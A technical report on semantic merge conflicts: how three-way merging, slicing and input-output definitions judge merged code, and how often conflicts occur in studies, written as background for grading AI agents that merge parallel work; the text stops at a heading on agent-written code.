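# Evaluating AI agents on semantic merge conflicts with the methods of software merge research

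## Three-way merging and the ways it fails

A version control system stores the history of a program's files and lets several people change the program at the same time. Each person edits a separate copy, and the system later merges the copies into one program that should contain everyone's changes. Git, the most widely used version control system, does most of the merging automatically. The merged program can be wrong even when Git reports no problem, and *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a small example of how this happens.

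A service reads and writes its prices directly in a database. One worker adds an in-memory cache that keeps each price after the first read, so that later reads are faster. A cached price goes stale when the real price changes, so this worker also edits the existing update function to delete the cached copy after every update. A second worker starts from the same original code, without seeing the cache, and adds a function that updates many prices at once. This function only writes to the database, which was all an update had to do in the original code.

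Each worker's version is correct. The edits sit in different parts of the code, so Git combines them and reports nothing. Now suppose that an item costs 100 and someone runs the merged program:

| Step | Price in database | Price in cache | Program returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 | none | |
| Read the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bulk update to 80 | 80 | 100 | |
| Read the price again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

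The last read should return 80. The cache requires every write to clear the cached price, but the bulk update does not clear it because its author could not have known about this requirement.

### Base, left, right and the merged version

A merge like this one starts from three texts. The *base* is the last version common to both lines of work, here the service without a cache. People then changed the base separately to produce the *left* version, which adds the cache, and the *right* version, which adds the bulk update. The names left and right are interchangeable. The *merged version* is the single program that should contain both sets of changes.

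A three-way merge uses the base to distinguish additions from deletions. If a line appears in left but not in right, you can't tell from those two files alone whether left's programmer added it or right's programmer deleted it. If the base has the line, right's programmer deleted it, and the merged version should leave it out.

As *Merging with diff3* (2017) explains, Git stores complete snapshots of the files rather than lists of edits, and reconstructs each side's changes at merge time by comparing that side with the base. If the history contains more than one last common version, Git merges those first and uses the result as the base. It ignores every version between the base and the two being merged, so a change that was undone can reappear. The Git manual describes how this happens when both sides make the same change and right's programmer later undoes it. Right is then identical to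 the base at that spot, so Git treats it as unchanged there and keeps left's change without any message.

### Aligning the texts

To reconstruct the changes, the tool has to work out which lines correspond, because line numbers shift. If left inserts something near the top of a file, "delete line 5" now deletes the wrong line. The usual method is diff3, named after a Unix program. It runs diff, an ordinary two-way comparison, between the base and left, and again between the base and right. Each comparison looks for the longest list of lines that occur in both files in the same order. Base lines that match on both sides become fixed points. Each contiguous region between two fixed points is a *hunk*, which the tool reconciles separately.

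Here is a settings file of eight lines. Neither side changed the headings, which are the lines that end in a colon, so they are the fixed points.

| Base | Left | Right | Merged version | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| server: | server: | server: | server: | |
| port 80 | port 8080 | port 8080 | port 8080 | both made the same change |
| limits: | limits: | limits: | limits: | |
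| timeout 30 | timeout 60 | timeout 30 | timeout 60 | only left changed |
| retry: | retry: | retry: | retry: | |
| attempts 3 | attempts 3 | attempts 5 | attempts 5 | only right changed |
| log: | log: | log: | log: | |
| level info | level debug | level warn | conflict | both changed, differently |

These four cases are the whole rule, and *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools* (Schesch, Featherman and colleagues, 2024) gives them as the resolution step of three-way merging in general. In the last case, Git copies both versions into the file between marker lines, and a person has to choose. Git accepts an identical change on both sides, like the one to the port, but descriptions of diff3 itself are stricter. *A Formal Investigation of Diff3* (Khanna, Kunal and Pierce, 2007) classes such a change as a "false" conflict, and GNU's *Merging From a Common Ancestor* also counts it as a conflict.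 The merge tool compares strings of characters, so nothing in the rule depends on what a port or a timeout is.

The alignment is less reliable than it looks in the table. In an example from Khanna and colleagues, the lines of the base file are the numbers 1 to 6. Left reorders them as 1, 4, 5, 2, 3, 6 and right as 1, 2, 4, 5, 3, 6. If diff matches 1, 2, 3 and 6 between the base and left, the fixed points are 1, 2 and 6. The merge then accepts left's insertion of 4 and 5 after line 1 and reports one conflict, between 2 and 6. Resolving that conflict with right's version puts 4 and 5 in the file twice. But 1, 4, 5, 6 is an equally long match between the base and left, and if diff picks it, the same three files produce two conflicts. Git's default merge uses a variant of diff called histogram, which chooses rare lines as fixed points over common ones such as a lone closing brace.

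Edits can conflict even when they are far apart in a file, though programmers tend to assume otherwise. Khanna and colleagues show that in a file that repeats the same two lines over and over, an edit at the top can conflict with an edit at the bottom, however long the untouched stretch between them. They also prove that a merge is free of conflicts if left changes only one end of the file, right changes only the other end, and the stretch between them contains a line that occurs exactly once in each of the three versions. Source code will often meet these conditions, since the line that opens a function is usually unique. The guarantee does not cover files that each side has edited in several places.

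Edits on neighbouring lines also conflict. If the left version changes line 10 and the right version changes line 11, no unchanged line separates the edits, so Git puts both in one hunk that differs in all three versions. Schesch and colleagues point out that this is just a consequence of how Git aligns the versions, though discussions of Git usually treat it as deliberate caution.

### Textual, build and semantic conflicts

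A *textual conflict* consists of overlapping edits that the version control system cannot combine and reports to the user. Schesch and colleagues illustrate it with a line that sets a variable called n. Left renames the variable to n_people, and right gives it a different value. All three versions of the line differ, so Git reports a conflict, although the two edits are compatible and a person would combine the new name with the new value in a few seconds. Textual conflicts take time to resolve, but the programmer knows that they exist and where they are.

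A merge with no reported conflict is a *clean merge*, and it can still fail in two ways. Suppose left renames a function from mult to multiply while right adds a new call to mult in another part of the file. (This example is also from Schesch and colleagues.) The edits are on different lines, so Git keeps both, and the merged version calls a function that no longer exists. In a language like Java, the program will not compile. This is a *build conflict*, a merge without textual conflict whose result does not compile or build. Building means turning source code into something that runs. The compiler will normally report the line where the error occurs.

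In a *semantic conflict*, the two sides' changes combine and the merged version builds, but it fails to keep a behaviour that one side intended or that both left unchanged. The price cache is an example. Santos de Jesus, Borba, Bonifácio and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis*, call roughly this kind of failure *interference*, and define a semantic conflict as interference that is undesired. They give an example within a single function, where an if-block removes weasel words such as "possibly" if there is a text at all. Right's programmer adds a second step inside the block, which removes duplicate words. Left's programmer tightens the condition so that the block runs only when the text contains weasel words. Each change is sensible on its own. Given "the the dog", right's version returns "the dog", but the merged version finds no weasel words, skips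 the block and returns "the the dog".

The line between build conflicts and semantic conflicts depends on the programming language. Python looks up a function's name only when it reaches the call. Xia and colleagues describe a Python module in which one task renames the function wrap1 to bracket1 and another adds a function, f1, that calls wrap1. After a clean merge, the module loads normally, and the error appears only when f1 is called. These are the same edits as in the mult example, but the conflict is semantic because the program still starts.

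Researchers do not agree on these names. Santos de Jesus and colleagues call a failure to compile a *static* semantic conflict and a failure at run time a *dynamic* one. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021) distinguishes textual, compiling and dynamic conflicts. Other authors name merge, build, test and production conflicts after the stage at which someone notices them. From here on, "semantic conflict" excludes build conflicts, because a compiler finds those mechanically and including them would make semantic conflicts look easier to detect than they are.

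### Tests and agents

Neither Git nor the compiler reports a semantic conflict, so developers usually have to find it by running the program. A *test suite* is a collection of small programs, each of which runs part of the main program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Developers run the suite after a change, and a failing test points to the behaviour that broke.

How much this helps with a merge depends on which tests people wrote. In the price example, right's programmer would naturally write a test that sets a price to 80 with the bulk update, reads it back and expects 80. That test passes on the merged version because the cache starts empty, so the read goes to the database and finds the new price. The failure appears only if the test also reads the price before the bulk update, and a programmer who doesn't know about the cache has little reason to add that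 read. Left's programmer would test the cache with the old update function, which clears it, so that test passes too.

These problems are much older than AI, but agents have made them more pressing. An *agent* here is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to finish a task. Developers now run several at once. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* explains how to give each session of its coding agent, Claude Code, a separate worktree. A worktree is a directory with its own files and branch (line of work), so one session can build a feature while another fixes a bug. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 agents. Each works in its own worktree and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its branch into the main version. Five branches make 10 pairs and thirty make 435, and in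 any pair one change may break something the other relies on.

Worktrees stop agents from overwriting each other's files, but they don't prevent failures like the one with the price cache. If anything, they make such failures more likely, because the second worker cannot see the cache until the merge. Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, makes the same complaint from a working programmer's perspective. Hall gives no measurements, but argues that the collisions human developers have always had come faster with agents, because agents can start overlapping work within seconds of each other and finish before any person has read either change. Dividing the work by file only partly helps, since one agent can change the format of a server's response while another, in different files, writes the page that reads it.

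After a collision, Hall advises establishing what behaviour each agent was trying to protect before choosing a fix. Hall warns that agents that simply reconcile each other's edits often produce a third implementation that nobody intended. A programmer who merges a colleague's branch into their own remembers what at least one side was for, but an agent that integrates two other agents' branches may have only the code, the tests and any task descriptions passed along to it.

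## What it means for a merge to preserve behaviour

Anyone who grades merges needs a definition of a correct one. In *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs*, Horwitz, Prins and Reps (1989) first considered, and rejected, the obvious definition that the merged version should do what both programmers wanted. In their formulation, each programmer has a specification, consisting of a condition on the program's starting state and another on its ending state, and the merged version has to satisfy both specifications. They rejected this definition because programmers do not normally write such specifications down, and because building a program from specifications is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case.

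They turned instead to what the programs compute. They assume that any difference in behaviour between base and one side is significant, and that the merged version must keep it. Left changes a variable's behaviour if, for some starting state, the variable ends with a different value in left than in base. The merged version must keep the values that left changed, the values that right changed, and the values on which all three versions agree. If base, left and right produce three different final values for one variable, the changes interfere, because the merged version can't match both sides. Most later definitions refine this one.

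### Comparing slices

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an edit changes behaviour. Suppose base leaves a variable x at 0. Left adds code that takes an input k, runs another program P for k steps, and sets x to 1 if P has stopped by then. Left always finishes, and it sets x to 1 for some k exactly when P eventually stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether an edit changes behaviour could therefore tell whether any program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

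Horwitz and colleagues therefore compare how the versions compute each value, and not the values themselves. A *slice* of a program at some point consists of every statement that might affect the value there. Their running example, in Python notation, adds up the numbers from 1 to 10:

```
total = 0
n = 1
while n <= 10:
    total = total + n
    n = n + 1
```

The slice for the final value of n leaves out both lines that assign to total, since neither affects n. The slice for the final value of total is the whole program, because n determines both what the loop adds and how often it runs.

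The algorithm finds slices using a *dependence graph*, whose nodes are the program's assignments and conditions. A control edge leads from a condition to the statements whose execution depends on it. A flow edge leads from an assignment to any statement that may use the assigned value. (Another kind of edge records the order of two assignments that can both reach the same later use.) Following control and flow edges backwards from a node gives its slice. Reps and Yang (1989), in *The Semantics of Program Slicing and Program Integration*, proved that each statement in a slice computes the same sequence of values as it does in the full program, for any starting state on which the full program stops. So if a statement has the same slice in base and in left, left's edits did not change its values.

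Suppose left adds two lines that compute the product of the same ten numbers, and right adds a line after the loop that computes their mean, total / 10. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It builds the dependence graphs of base, left and right.
2. On each side it finds the *affected points*, which are the statements that are new or whose slice differs from the one in base. In left these are the two product lines, and in right the line that computes the mean.
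3. It finds the *preserved points*, whose slices are identical in all three versions. Here these are all the statements of base.
4. It joins the slices of left's affected points, right's affected points and the preserved points into one graph.
5. It checks that every affected point has the same slice in the joined graph as in the version it came from, and reports interference if one does not.
6. It turns the joined graph back into a program, or reports interference if no program has that graph.

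This pair of changes passes, and the merged program computes a total of 55, a product of 3,628,800 and a mean of 5.5. If left's change instead added an extra 1 inside the loop whenever total exceeded 5 after an addition, left's total would be 63. The slice of the mean in the joined graph would then contain this extra addition, which is not in right's slice, so the algorithm would report interference. A textual merge would accept the two edits because unchanged lines separate them, and the merged program would compute a mean of 6.3.

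A merged program that passes is guaranteed to stop with the final values that the definition requires, from any starting state on which base, left and right all stop without an error. But the guarantee covers only a tiny language that has simple variables, assignments, conditions and loops, and no functions, arrays or printed output. Horwitz, Reps and Binkley extended slicing to procedure calls in *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs*, using a larger graph. The algorithm also relies on an editor that gives every statement a permanent tag, so that it can recognise the statement in all three versions, and Git has no such tags. Turning the graph back into a program is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, though Horwitz and colleagues expected difficult cases to be rare.

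Comparing slices catches every change in behaviour within this language, but it also flags edits that leave behaviour unchanged. If left rewrites n + n as 2 * n, the slice changes even though the value stays the same. *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations* describes a later method that allows for rewrites that preserve behaviour. Scale was a bigger obstacle. In *Using Information Flow to Estimate Interference Between Developers Same Method Contributions*, Barros Filho and Borba (2024) knew of no available merge tool of this kind, and they note that building a dependence graph of the full program for every version takes too much computation.

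### The input-output condition

Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri (2018), in *Verified Three-Way Program Merge*, leave graphs out of the definition and compare only outputs. Give all four versions the same input. For every input and every output:

- where left's output differs from base's, the merged output must equal left's;
- where right's output differs from base's, the merged output must equal right's;
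- where neither differs, the merged output must equal base's.

An output here is any effect the programmer considers relevant, such as a returned value, a changed field or a printed line. The condition for preserving behaviour applies the rule of three-way text merging to outputs instead of lines. Both versions may make the same change to an output, but if they change it differently, no merge is acceptable.

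Applying the rule to lines and applying it to outputs can give opposite verdicts. Suppose two programmers fix the same bug by adding 1 to x, each in a different place. A textual tool keeps both edits, and the merged version adds 2. Or suppose that a condition has its two branches the wrong way round, and left swaps the branches while right reverses the comparison. The edits overlap, so a textual tool reports a conflict, although either version by itself would be a correct merge. (*On the Correctness of Software Merge* (2025) defines correctness on syntax instead, and requires a merge to parse and to be "universal", roughly that it contains both sides' edits and nothing more.)

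The requirement about unchanged outputs is easy to overlook. Sousa and colleagues open with a C function that requests memory and checks twice that the request succeeded. Left removes the first check as redundant and right removes the second, so each side still has one. Git's merge removes both, and the merged program crashes when the machine runs out of memory, which none of the other three versions does. A grader that looked only for each side's new behaviour would miss the crash.

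As written, the definition doesn't cover this crash either, because it applies only to inputs on which all four versions finish normally. The guarantee of Horwitz and colleagues, by contrast, includes that the merged version finishes. The formula that Sousa and colleagues print for their verifier is weaker still. It accepts a merge if the requirements about left's and right's changes hold, or if all four versions agree on everything. When base, left and right agree, the requirements about changes hold trivially, so the formula accepts any merged output. Anyone who builds a grader from this work should state the requirement about unchanged outputs separately and count a new crash as a violation.

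### Proving that a merge meets the condition

Sousa and colleagues built SafeMerge, a verifier for Java. It compares the syntax trees of the four versions, extracts a shared program with holes, and represents each version as a list of statements that fill those holes. One example, from RxJava, a library for event-driven programs, is a method that runs scheduled actions up to a given time. Left moves the line that sets the clock from inside the loop to just after it. Right makes the loop skip cancelled actions. The shared program has holes at the clock line's old position, at its new position, and where the loop runs an action.

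SafeMerge simplifies the code outside the holes by recording only which variables a result depends on and treating the result as an unknown function of them. The function is the same in all four versions, so equal inputs give equal results, whatever the function computes. For the holes, SafeMerge builds a *product program*, a single program that executes the four versions' edits on separate copies of the variables and runs matching loops in lockstep. This lets it establish simple equalities that hold after every pass through the loop. In the RxJava method, the merged version's clock always equals left's, right's clock equals base's, and the merged version's actions have the same effect as right's. An automatic theorem prover, Z3, then checks whether these equalities imply the condition for each output. If the proof succeeds, it covers every input.

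SafeMerge proved the condition for 39 of 52 merges from nine Java projects, in half a second on average, and gave warnings for the other 13. When Sousa and colleagues inspected the warnings, they found 11 real violations and 2 false alarms. The sample doesn't support their conclusion that the tool can verify 75% of merges that occur in practice. An earlier version of the paper, *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (2018), explains how they chose the 52. They started with 1,998 merges in which both sides had changed a Java file. In 235 cases both sides had changed the same method and the result differed from base, left and right. They then dropped methods without visible effects and methods with features that SafeMerge could not handle. So 75% is the success rate on cases that suit the tool, and the results don't show how often SafeMerge would verify ordinary merges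 or how often those merges violate the condition.

Of the 11 violations, 3 were in merges that a textual tool had produced without reporting a conflict. The other 8 were in merges that a developer had probably resolved by hand. In one of these, left had added two alternatives to a condition and right had added one, both loosening it, and the merge kept only left's. Sousa and colleagues point out that this need not be a bug, since a developer may drop someone else's change on purpose.

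SafeMerge analyses one method at a time and assumes that the methods called by that one are free of conflicts. It could not find the price cache failure, where no method contains edits from both sides. It also doesn't model threads, exceptions or loops that never end.

### What cheaper checks give up

Barros Filho and Borba analyse only the merged version and look for *information flow*, where something computed on a line changed by one side can affect a line changed by the other. This needs only one dependence graph, while the algorithm of Horwitz and colleagues needs several, but without the base version the tool can't check whether a value changed. Of the 35 merges with information flow that Barros Filho and Borba examined by hand, only 15 had real interference. The method also misses deletions, because deleted lines are not in the merged version.

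*RefFilter* (Lira, Borba and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false alarm from this kind of analysis. The left branch moves a tax calculation into its own function, and the right branch changes the discount. The new price from the right branch flows into the line edited in the left branch, so the tool reports interference. But the left branch's edit doesn't change behaviour, so the merged version returns the same price as the right branch.

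A check that takes even less work looks only at which parts of the program depend on which others. *DeltaImpactFinder* (Días, Polito and colleagues, 2015) lists the dependencies that a change adds or removes in its own branch and compares them with those it adds or removes in the receiving branch. In the paper's example, a log has one method that records a single message and another that records a list by calling the first method for each message. Left adds a filtered log, which replaces the single-message method with one that drops unwanted messages. Right rewrites the list method to store messages directly. The merge is clean, but the filtered log no longer filters lists. The comparison finds this, because the call from the list method to the filter is missing after the merge. Días and colleagues also treat finding no differences as a sign that the merge is safe, but a function can start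 to return a different number without any change in what it calls. They built a prototype and left its evaluation to future work.

Tests can miss a failure, as they did with the price cache. But if a program always gives the same result on the same input, a difference between two versions on a test input is a real difference in behaviour, not a false alarm of the kind some analyses raise.

### Three types of interference

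Lira and colleagues define interference over the state of a running program, which includes its variables, object fields and arrays. They start all four versions from the same initial conditions and compare the final value of each element. The numbers in the table are made up for illustration:

| Type | When it occurs | Base | Left | Right | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divergent updates (Type I) | base, left and right all differ | 100 | 110 | 95 | any value |
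| Non-preserving integration (Type II) | the merged version loses a value that one side changed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Emergent divergence (Type III) | base, left and right agree, but the merged version differs | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 |

The middle row is the bug that two programmers fixed in different places. The last row is a variation on the memory checks. A function limits discounts to 50% in two places, and each side removes one limit as redundant. The merged function has no limit, so someone who asks for an 80% discount gets it.

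When grading, it is useful to separate failures caused by the changes from failures caused by the merge. Divergent updates depend only on base, left and right, so you can recognise them before anyone attempts a merge, and no merged version can meet the input-output condition when they occur. If there are no divergent updates and the merge still loses a value or creates a new one, an acceptable value existed for that output and the merge failed to produce it. Only this second kind of failure is evidence of the skill of whoever did the merging.

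The definition doesn't settle which differences count. Horwitz and colleagues have the programmer list the variables whose final values matter. Lira and colleagues count every element of the state, which can include a temporary variable that nothing reads. Barros Filho and Borba describe a similar choice for a single method. In an *open-world* view, any change in what the method does can count as interference, since other programs might call it in any way. In a *closed-world* view, only effects on the behaviour of the program at hand count. The closed-world view leads to fewer irrelevant alarms, but under it a merge can pass even if it has broken a method for inputs the program doesn't yet use.

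### Interference and intent

Suppose a shop's base program returns a price of 100, and two developers make divergent updates to it. The left version adds a 10% tax and returns 110, and the right version takes 5 off and returns 95. The developers want both changes, but the changes interfere under all the definitions above, because no program can return 110 and 95 at once. A merged version returns 95 × 1.1 = 104.5 if it applies the discount first, and 110 − 5 = 105 if it applies the tax first. The correct price depends on the order, which neither developer stated because each saw only one of the changes.

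Even if each change is described as an effect instead of a value, somebody still has to choose between 104.5 and 105. "The price is 10% higher than it would be without the tax" is true only of 104.5, and "the price is 5 lower than it would be without the discount" is true only of 105.

Suppose that right's discount is 5% instead of a fixed 5. Right still returns 95, but the merged price is now 104.5 in either order. Both cases count as interference under the definitions because the three numbers compared are the same, 100, 110 and 95. Yet the percentage discount has an obvious merged result, while the fixed discount requires a decision about the order. Horwitz, Prins and Reps noticed a similar problem with printed output. If each side adds a line, their method reports interference, even where printing both lines would be acceptable.

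This is why only undesired interference counts as a semantic conflict. Barros Filho and Borba illustrate this with an example based on a merge in OpenTripPlanner, a journey planner. A method decides whether one state of a journey is better than another, and returns "no" immediately if the two are not comparable, for instance if only one of them involves a rented bicycle. Left adds another early "no", for parked bicycles, and right changes the calculation at the end of the method. After the merge, some comparisons that used to reach right's calculation no longer do, so left has interfered with right. This interference is desired if the planner should never rank states of different kinds, but the same code has a bug if parked bicycles were meant to be an exception.

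The definitions can also accept the wrong merge. In another example from Barros Filho and Borba, a bill has three items priced at 10, 50 and 300. Left takes 10% off items that cost more than 100, which lowers the total from 360 to 330. Right computes the mean price by dividing the total by the number of items, and gets 120. The merge gives a total of 330 and a mean of 110. Barros Filho and Borba call this a semantic conflict because right's version gave 120. But if right's programmer wanted the average amount that customers pay per item, 110 is correct. The input-output condition accepts only a total of 330 with a mean of 120, which would then be wrong. Sousa and colleagues describe their condition as sufficient but not necessary for a correct merge, and say that judging the exceptions takes information from the programmer. This example suggests that the condition is not sufficient either,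 because it preserves the particular numbers that each side produced, while a programmer may have meant a relation between them.

A grader therefore needs a statement of intent for merges like these, such as the specifications that Horwitz and colleagues set aside. If left's specification requires tax to apply to the price after discounts, and right's requires the discount to come off the price before tax, then 104.5 is correct and 105 is an error. If one specification requires the program to return 110 and the other requires 95, no merged version can satisfy both, and the right response is to ask the developers. Agents usually start from a written task, which many programmers in 1989 didn't have, but a request to "add 10% tax" still leaves the order open. With only the three versions of the code, a grader can establish that the tax and the discount interfere, but it can't determine which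 price is right.

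## Which merges are hard, and how often they occur

Git records the two versions that went into each merge (left and right) and can find their last common version (base). Researchers can therefore rerun an old merge and see whether Git reports a conflict. If it doesn't, they can build the merged version and run the project's tests. The history also contains the developer's resolution. Most of what researchers know about how often conflicts occur comes from such replays. Replays miss merges that developers abandoned and merges that left no such record, for instance because a developer copied changes across by hand.

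### How often Git reports a conflict

*Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (Brun, Holmes et al., 2011) replayed 3,562 merges from nine open-source projects and found textual conflicts in 564, or 16%. The rate in individual projects ranged from 7% to 42%. Later studies of Java projects used much larger samples and found similar rates. *An empirical investigation into merge conflicts and their effect on software quality* (Brindescu, Ahmed et al., 2019) replayed 36,122 merges from 143 projects, and 19.3% conflicted. It excluded projects without any conflicts, which raises the rate a little. *A Characterization Study of Merge Conflicts in Java Projects* (Shen, Gulzar et al., 2023) found textual conflicts in 15,886 of 117,218 merges from 208 projects, or 13.6%.

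Ghiotto, Murta, Barros and van der Hoek studied the most projects, examining conflicts in 2,731 Java projects on GitHub. They analyzed the history of five projects by hand and then automated the analysis for the rest. Shen and Meng, who built a benchmark of merge conflicts, cite them for a rate of 8% to 21% across five projects.

Git reports a conflict in very roughly one in six merges in ordinary open-source projects. The rate can be far higher when two versions stay separate permanently. Microsoft's Edge browser is a fork of Chromium (a separately developed copy that keeps taking in the original's changes). In *Can Program Synthesis be Used to Learn Merge Conflict Resolutions?*, Pan and colleagues (2021) studied merges from the main branch into the fork over several weeks in spring 2020. On average, 80.4% of these merges conflicted, producing about 258 conflicting files a week.

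### What developers do with a reported conflict

Most textual conflicts have a simple resolution. Shen and colleagues inspected a sample of 385 by hand. In 65 of them, the two sides had only edited neighbouring lines. Of the other 320, developers resolved 206 by keeping all of one side's edits and dropping the other's, 64 by keeping both sides' edits unchanged, and 47 by doing something more, such as adapting one side's code or adding new lines. Nobody resolved the remaining 3.

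The developer's choice of side often followed a rule that an outsider could guess. In 30 conflicts, the two sides had moved the same library to different versions and the developer kept one of them. Developers kept the higher version in 26 of these. When one side had deleted code that the other had edited, and the developer kept one side, developers kept the deletion in 36 of 47 cases.

Dropping one side's edits loses nothing when both sides insert code at the same place and the insertion that is kept contains all of the other. In other cases, a developer did discard a colleague's work, and it is rarely clear from the history whether that was a decision or a mistake.

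According to *Towards Semi Automated Merge Conflict Resolution*, Ghiotto and colleagues found that many conflicting hunks already contain every line of the final result, so a tool could propose different arrangements of those lines. But they also found that conflicts vary a lot in complexity. From this, Owhadi-Kareshk, Nadi and Rubin (2019) infer in *Predicting Merge Conflicts in Collaborative Software Development* that no single automatic tool is likely to resolve every type.

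The harder conflicts are those in which both sides changed the program's logic in the same place. Brindescu and colleagues sorted 606 conflicts by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier put 59% of conflicts in this harder group, 15% in a group where unrelated changes to the logic overlapped, and 23% in a group that differed only in formatting. Brindescu and colleagues call the harder group "semantic", but Git had reported all of these conflicts, so they are not semantic conflicts as this report defines them.

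Brindescu and colleagues also followed each statement through the project's later history and counted the commits (saved changes) that fixed it. Code from a conflict was twice as likely to have a bug as other code, and code from conflicts with entangled logic was 26 times as likely to have one as code from other conflicts. These figures are rough because a second classifier identified bug fixes from the words of the commit messages. In testing it found only 43% of the fixes, and 37% of the commits it labelled as fixes were something else. The bug-fix category also included commits described as "cleanup", "optimize" or "simplify". In addition, code that many people edit will have more conflicts and more bugs even if everyone merges perfectly. The study gives a good reason to check entangled conflicts for bugs, but it doesn't show that bad merging caused them.

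### Failures after a clean merge

Brun and colleagues studied nine projects, three of which had test suites they could run. For these three, they built and tested each merged version that Git produced without a conflict. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Project | Merges | Textual conflicts | Build failures | Test failures | Share of clean merges that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
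| Git | 1,362 | 227 | 2 | 53 | 5% |
| Perl 5 | 185 | 14 | 7 | 51 | 34% |
| Voldemort | 147 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 16% |
| Total | 1,694 | 266 | 24 | 109 | 9% |

Of 1,428 clean merges, 133 (9%) failed to build or failed a test. The text of the paper reports the failure rate as 33% of 399 clean merges, but 399 is the total number of conflicts in the table, including textual ones. The 33% is therefore the share of all conflicts that Git did not detect.

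One of the failures in Voldemort, a storage system, came from a merge of two branches that differed by 63,413 lines. Git merged them without reporting a conflict. A test that had passed on both branches then failed because the merge had made a configuration file invalid.

Shen and colleagues took the same steps on a much larger scale and found far fewer failures. Of 101,332 clean merges, they identified build conflicts in 79 and test failures in 33, which together make 0.1%. That is more than eighty times lower than the 9% from the older study, and most of the gap probably comes from the methods:

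- Shen and colleagues counted a test failure only if left and right had each passed all their tests. Brun and colleagues assumed for simplicity that developers commit only when their tests pass, and they don't report checking this for every merge. A test that was already failing on one branch could therefore count as a conflict, which makes 9% too high.
- Shen and colleagues could find a failure only where the old code still builds, and they don't report how many of the 101,332 merges got that far. It may be a small part. Brindescu and colleagues had to drop 188 of 500 Java projects because more than half of the merge commits no longer compiled, for reasons such as missing libraries. This makes 0.1% too low.

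The 33 merges with failing tests contained 46 separate conflicts. In 28 of them, the test code itself did not compile, sometimes because both sides had added the same helper method. These are build conflicts that appeared late because Java projects compile their tests after the main program. In 11, one side had changed what the program does and the other had added a test for the old behaviour. Shen and colleagues could not explain the remaining 7. Their search of 117,218 merges therefore found at most 18 conflicts about the program's behaviour, and some of those are doubtful. In one, one side had reworded an error message and the other had added a test that expected the old wording. The program was correct, so the developer fixed the test.

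### What makes a merge hard

A merge can be hard in three ways that people tend to confuse. Git may be more likely to report a conflict, the conflict may take more work to resolve, or the merge may be more likely to go wrong unnoticed. The factors usually blamed for hard merges differ in which of these they affect.

| Cause | Git reports a conflict more often | Harder to resolve | Goes wrong unnoticed more often |
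| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large or long-separated changes | yes | probably | plausible, but not measured |
| Refactoring | probably | yes, if mixed with other edits | mainly in languages without a compiler check |
| Changed interfaces | no, but the compiler often reports an error | usually not | only where the compiler can't see the change |
| Distant dependencies | no | yes, because the cause is hard to find | yes |

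**Size and time apart.** In their journal version, Brun and colleagues (2013), in *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, traced conflicts back to the moment they arose. In 93% of cases the two versions would have merged cleanly at some earlier point. And 20% of the pairs that could have merged cleanly became conflicts because the developers waited. Once a conflict existed, it lasted 3.2 days on average, with a median of 0.7 days. (The 2011 paper had put the average at 9.8 days.)

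The size of the changes alone is a poor predictor of conflicts in human-written code. Shen and colleagues describe a study by Leßenich and others, who asked 41 developers what makes conflicts likely. None of the seven indicators the developers named, such as the number of files changed on both branches, predicted how often conflicts occurred. *The Life-Cycle of Merge Conflicts* (Nelson, 2019) notes that conflicts are harder to resolve when the two sides have diverged a lot. More edits on each side also create more pairs that could interfere silently, but nobody has measured how fast that risk grows.

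**Refactoring.** Refactoring code means reorganising it without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable or moving a few lines into their own function. Owhadi-Kareshk and colleagues cite a study in which 22% of the Git conflicts analysed had refactoring in the conflicting code. This number alone doesn't show that refactoring causes conflicts, since code that merges cleanly has often been refactored too. But the same research group found that some types of refactoring, such as moving lines into a new function, are more closely related to conflicts than others.

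An example from Brindescu and colleagues shows why such conflicts take effort. Two variables had been renamed, and the same lines also introduced and used a third variable. Resolving the conflict means keeping the right names and using the new variable wherever it belongs. If the renaming and the other side's edit don't overlap, they merge cleanly, but the leftover old name causes a build conflict in Java or a semantic conflict in Python, as in the mult and wrap1 examples.

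**Changed interfaces.** A piece of code's interface is what the rest of the program has to know to use it, such as a method's name and the inputs it takes. Changes to interfaces cause nearly all build conflicts. In 68 of the 107 that Shen and colleagues examined, one side had changed something that the other had started to use, and in another 31, one side had deleted it. In one of these, left moved the project to a new version of a search library while right added a call to a method that only the old version had.

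da Silva, Borba and Pires (2022), in *Build Conflicts in The Wild*, looked for build conflicts in 451 Java projects by reading the logs of Travis, a service that builds a project automatically after each change. They collected 239 and found the same main cause, as *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (2025) summarises. Developers often fixed a renamed item by updating the reference to it, and often brought a deleted item back.

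These conflicts are usually easy to repair once the compiler has reported them. In 78 of 105 cases, developers kept both sides' edits and added a small fix. In 64 of those 78, the fix resembled one that a programmer had already made elsewhere on one of the branches. For example, a programmer who renames a method on the right branch has normally updated all the existing calls to it there, and the new call on the left branch needs the same update. An agent that reads both branches can copy the earlier fix.

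**Distant dependencies.** In cases like the price cache, one part of the program relies on another, possibly in a different file, and each side of the merge edits one of them. All 39 test conflicts that Shen and colleagues could explain came from edits to different program elements, so a verifier like SafeMerge, which examines one method at a time, would have missed them all. The cause is also hard to find afterwards. Shen and colleagues failed to locate it for 7 of the 46 test conflicts but only 2 of the 107 build conflicts. A compiler error normally names the missing item, whereas a test may not fail at all, and one that does fail shows where the wrong result appeared, which can be far from its cause.

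### Conflicts in agent-written code

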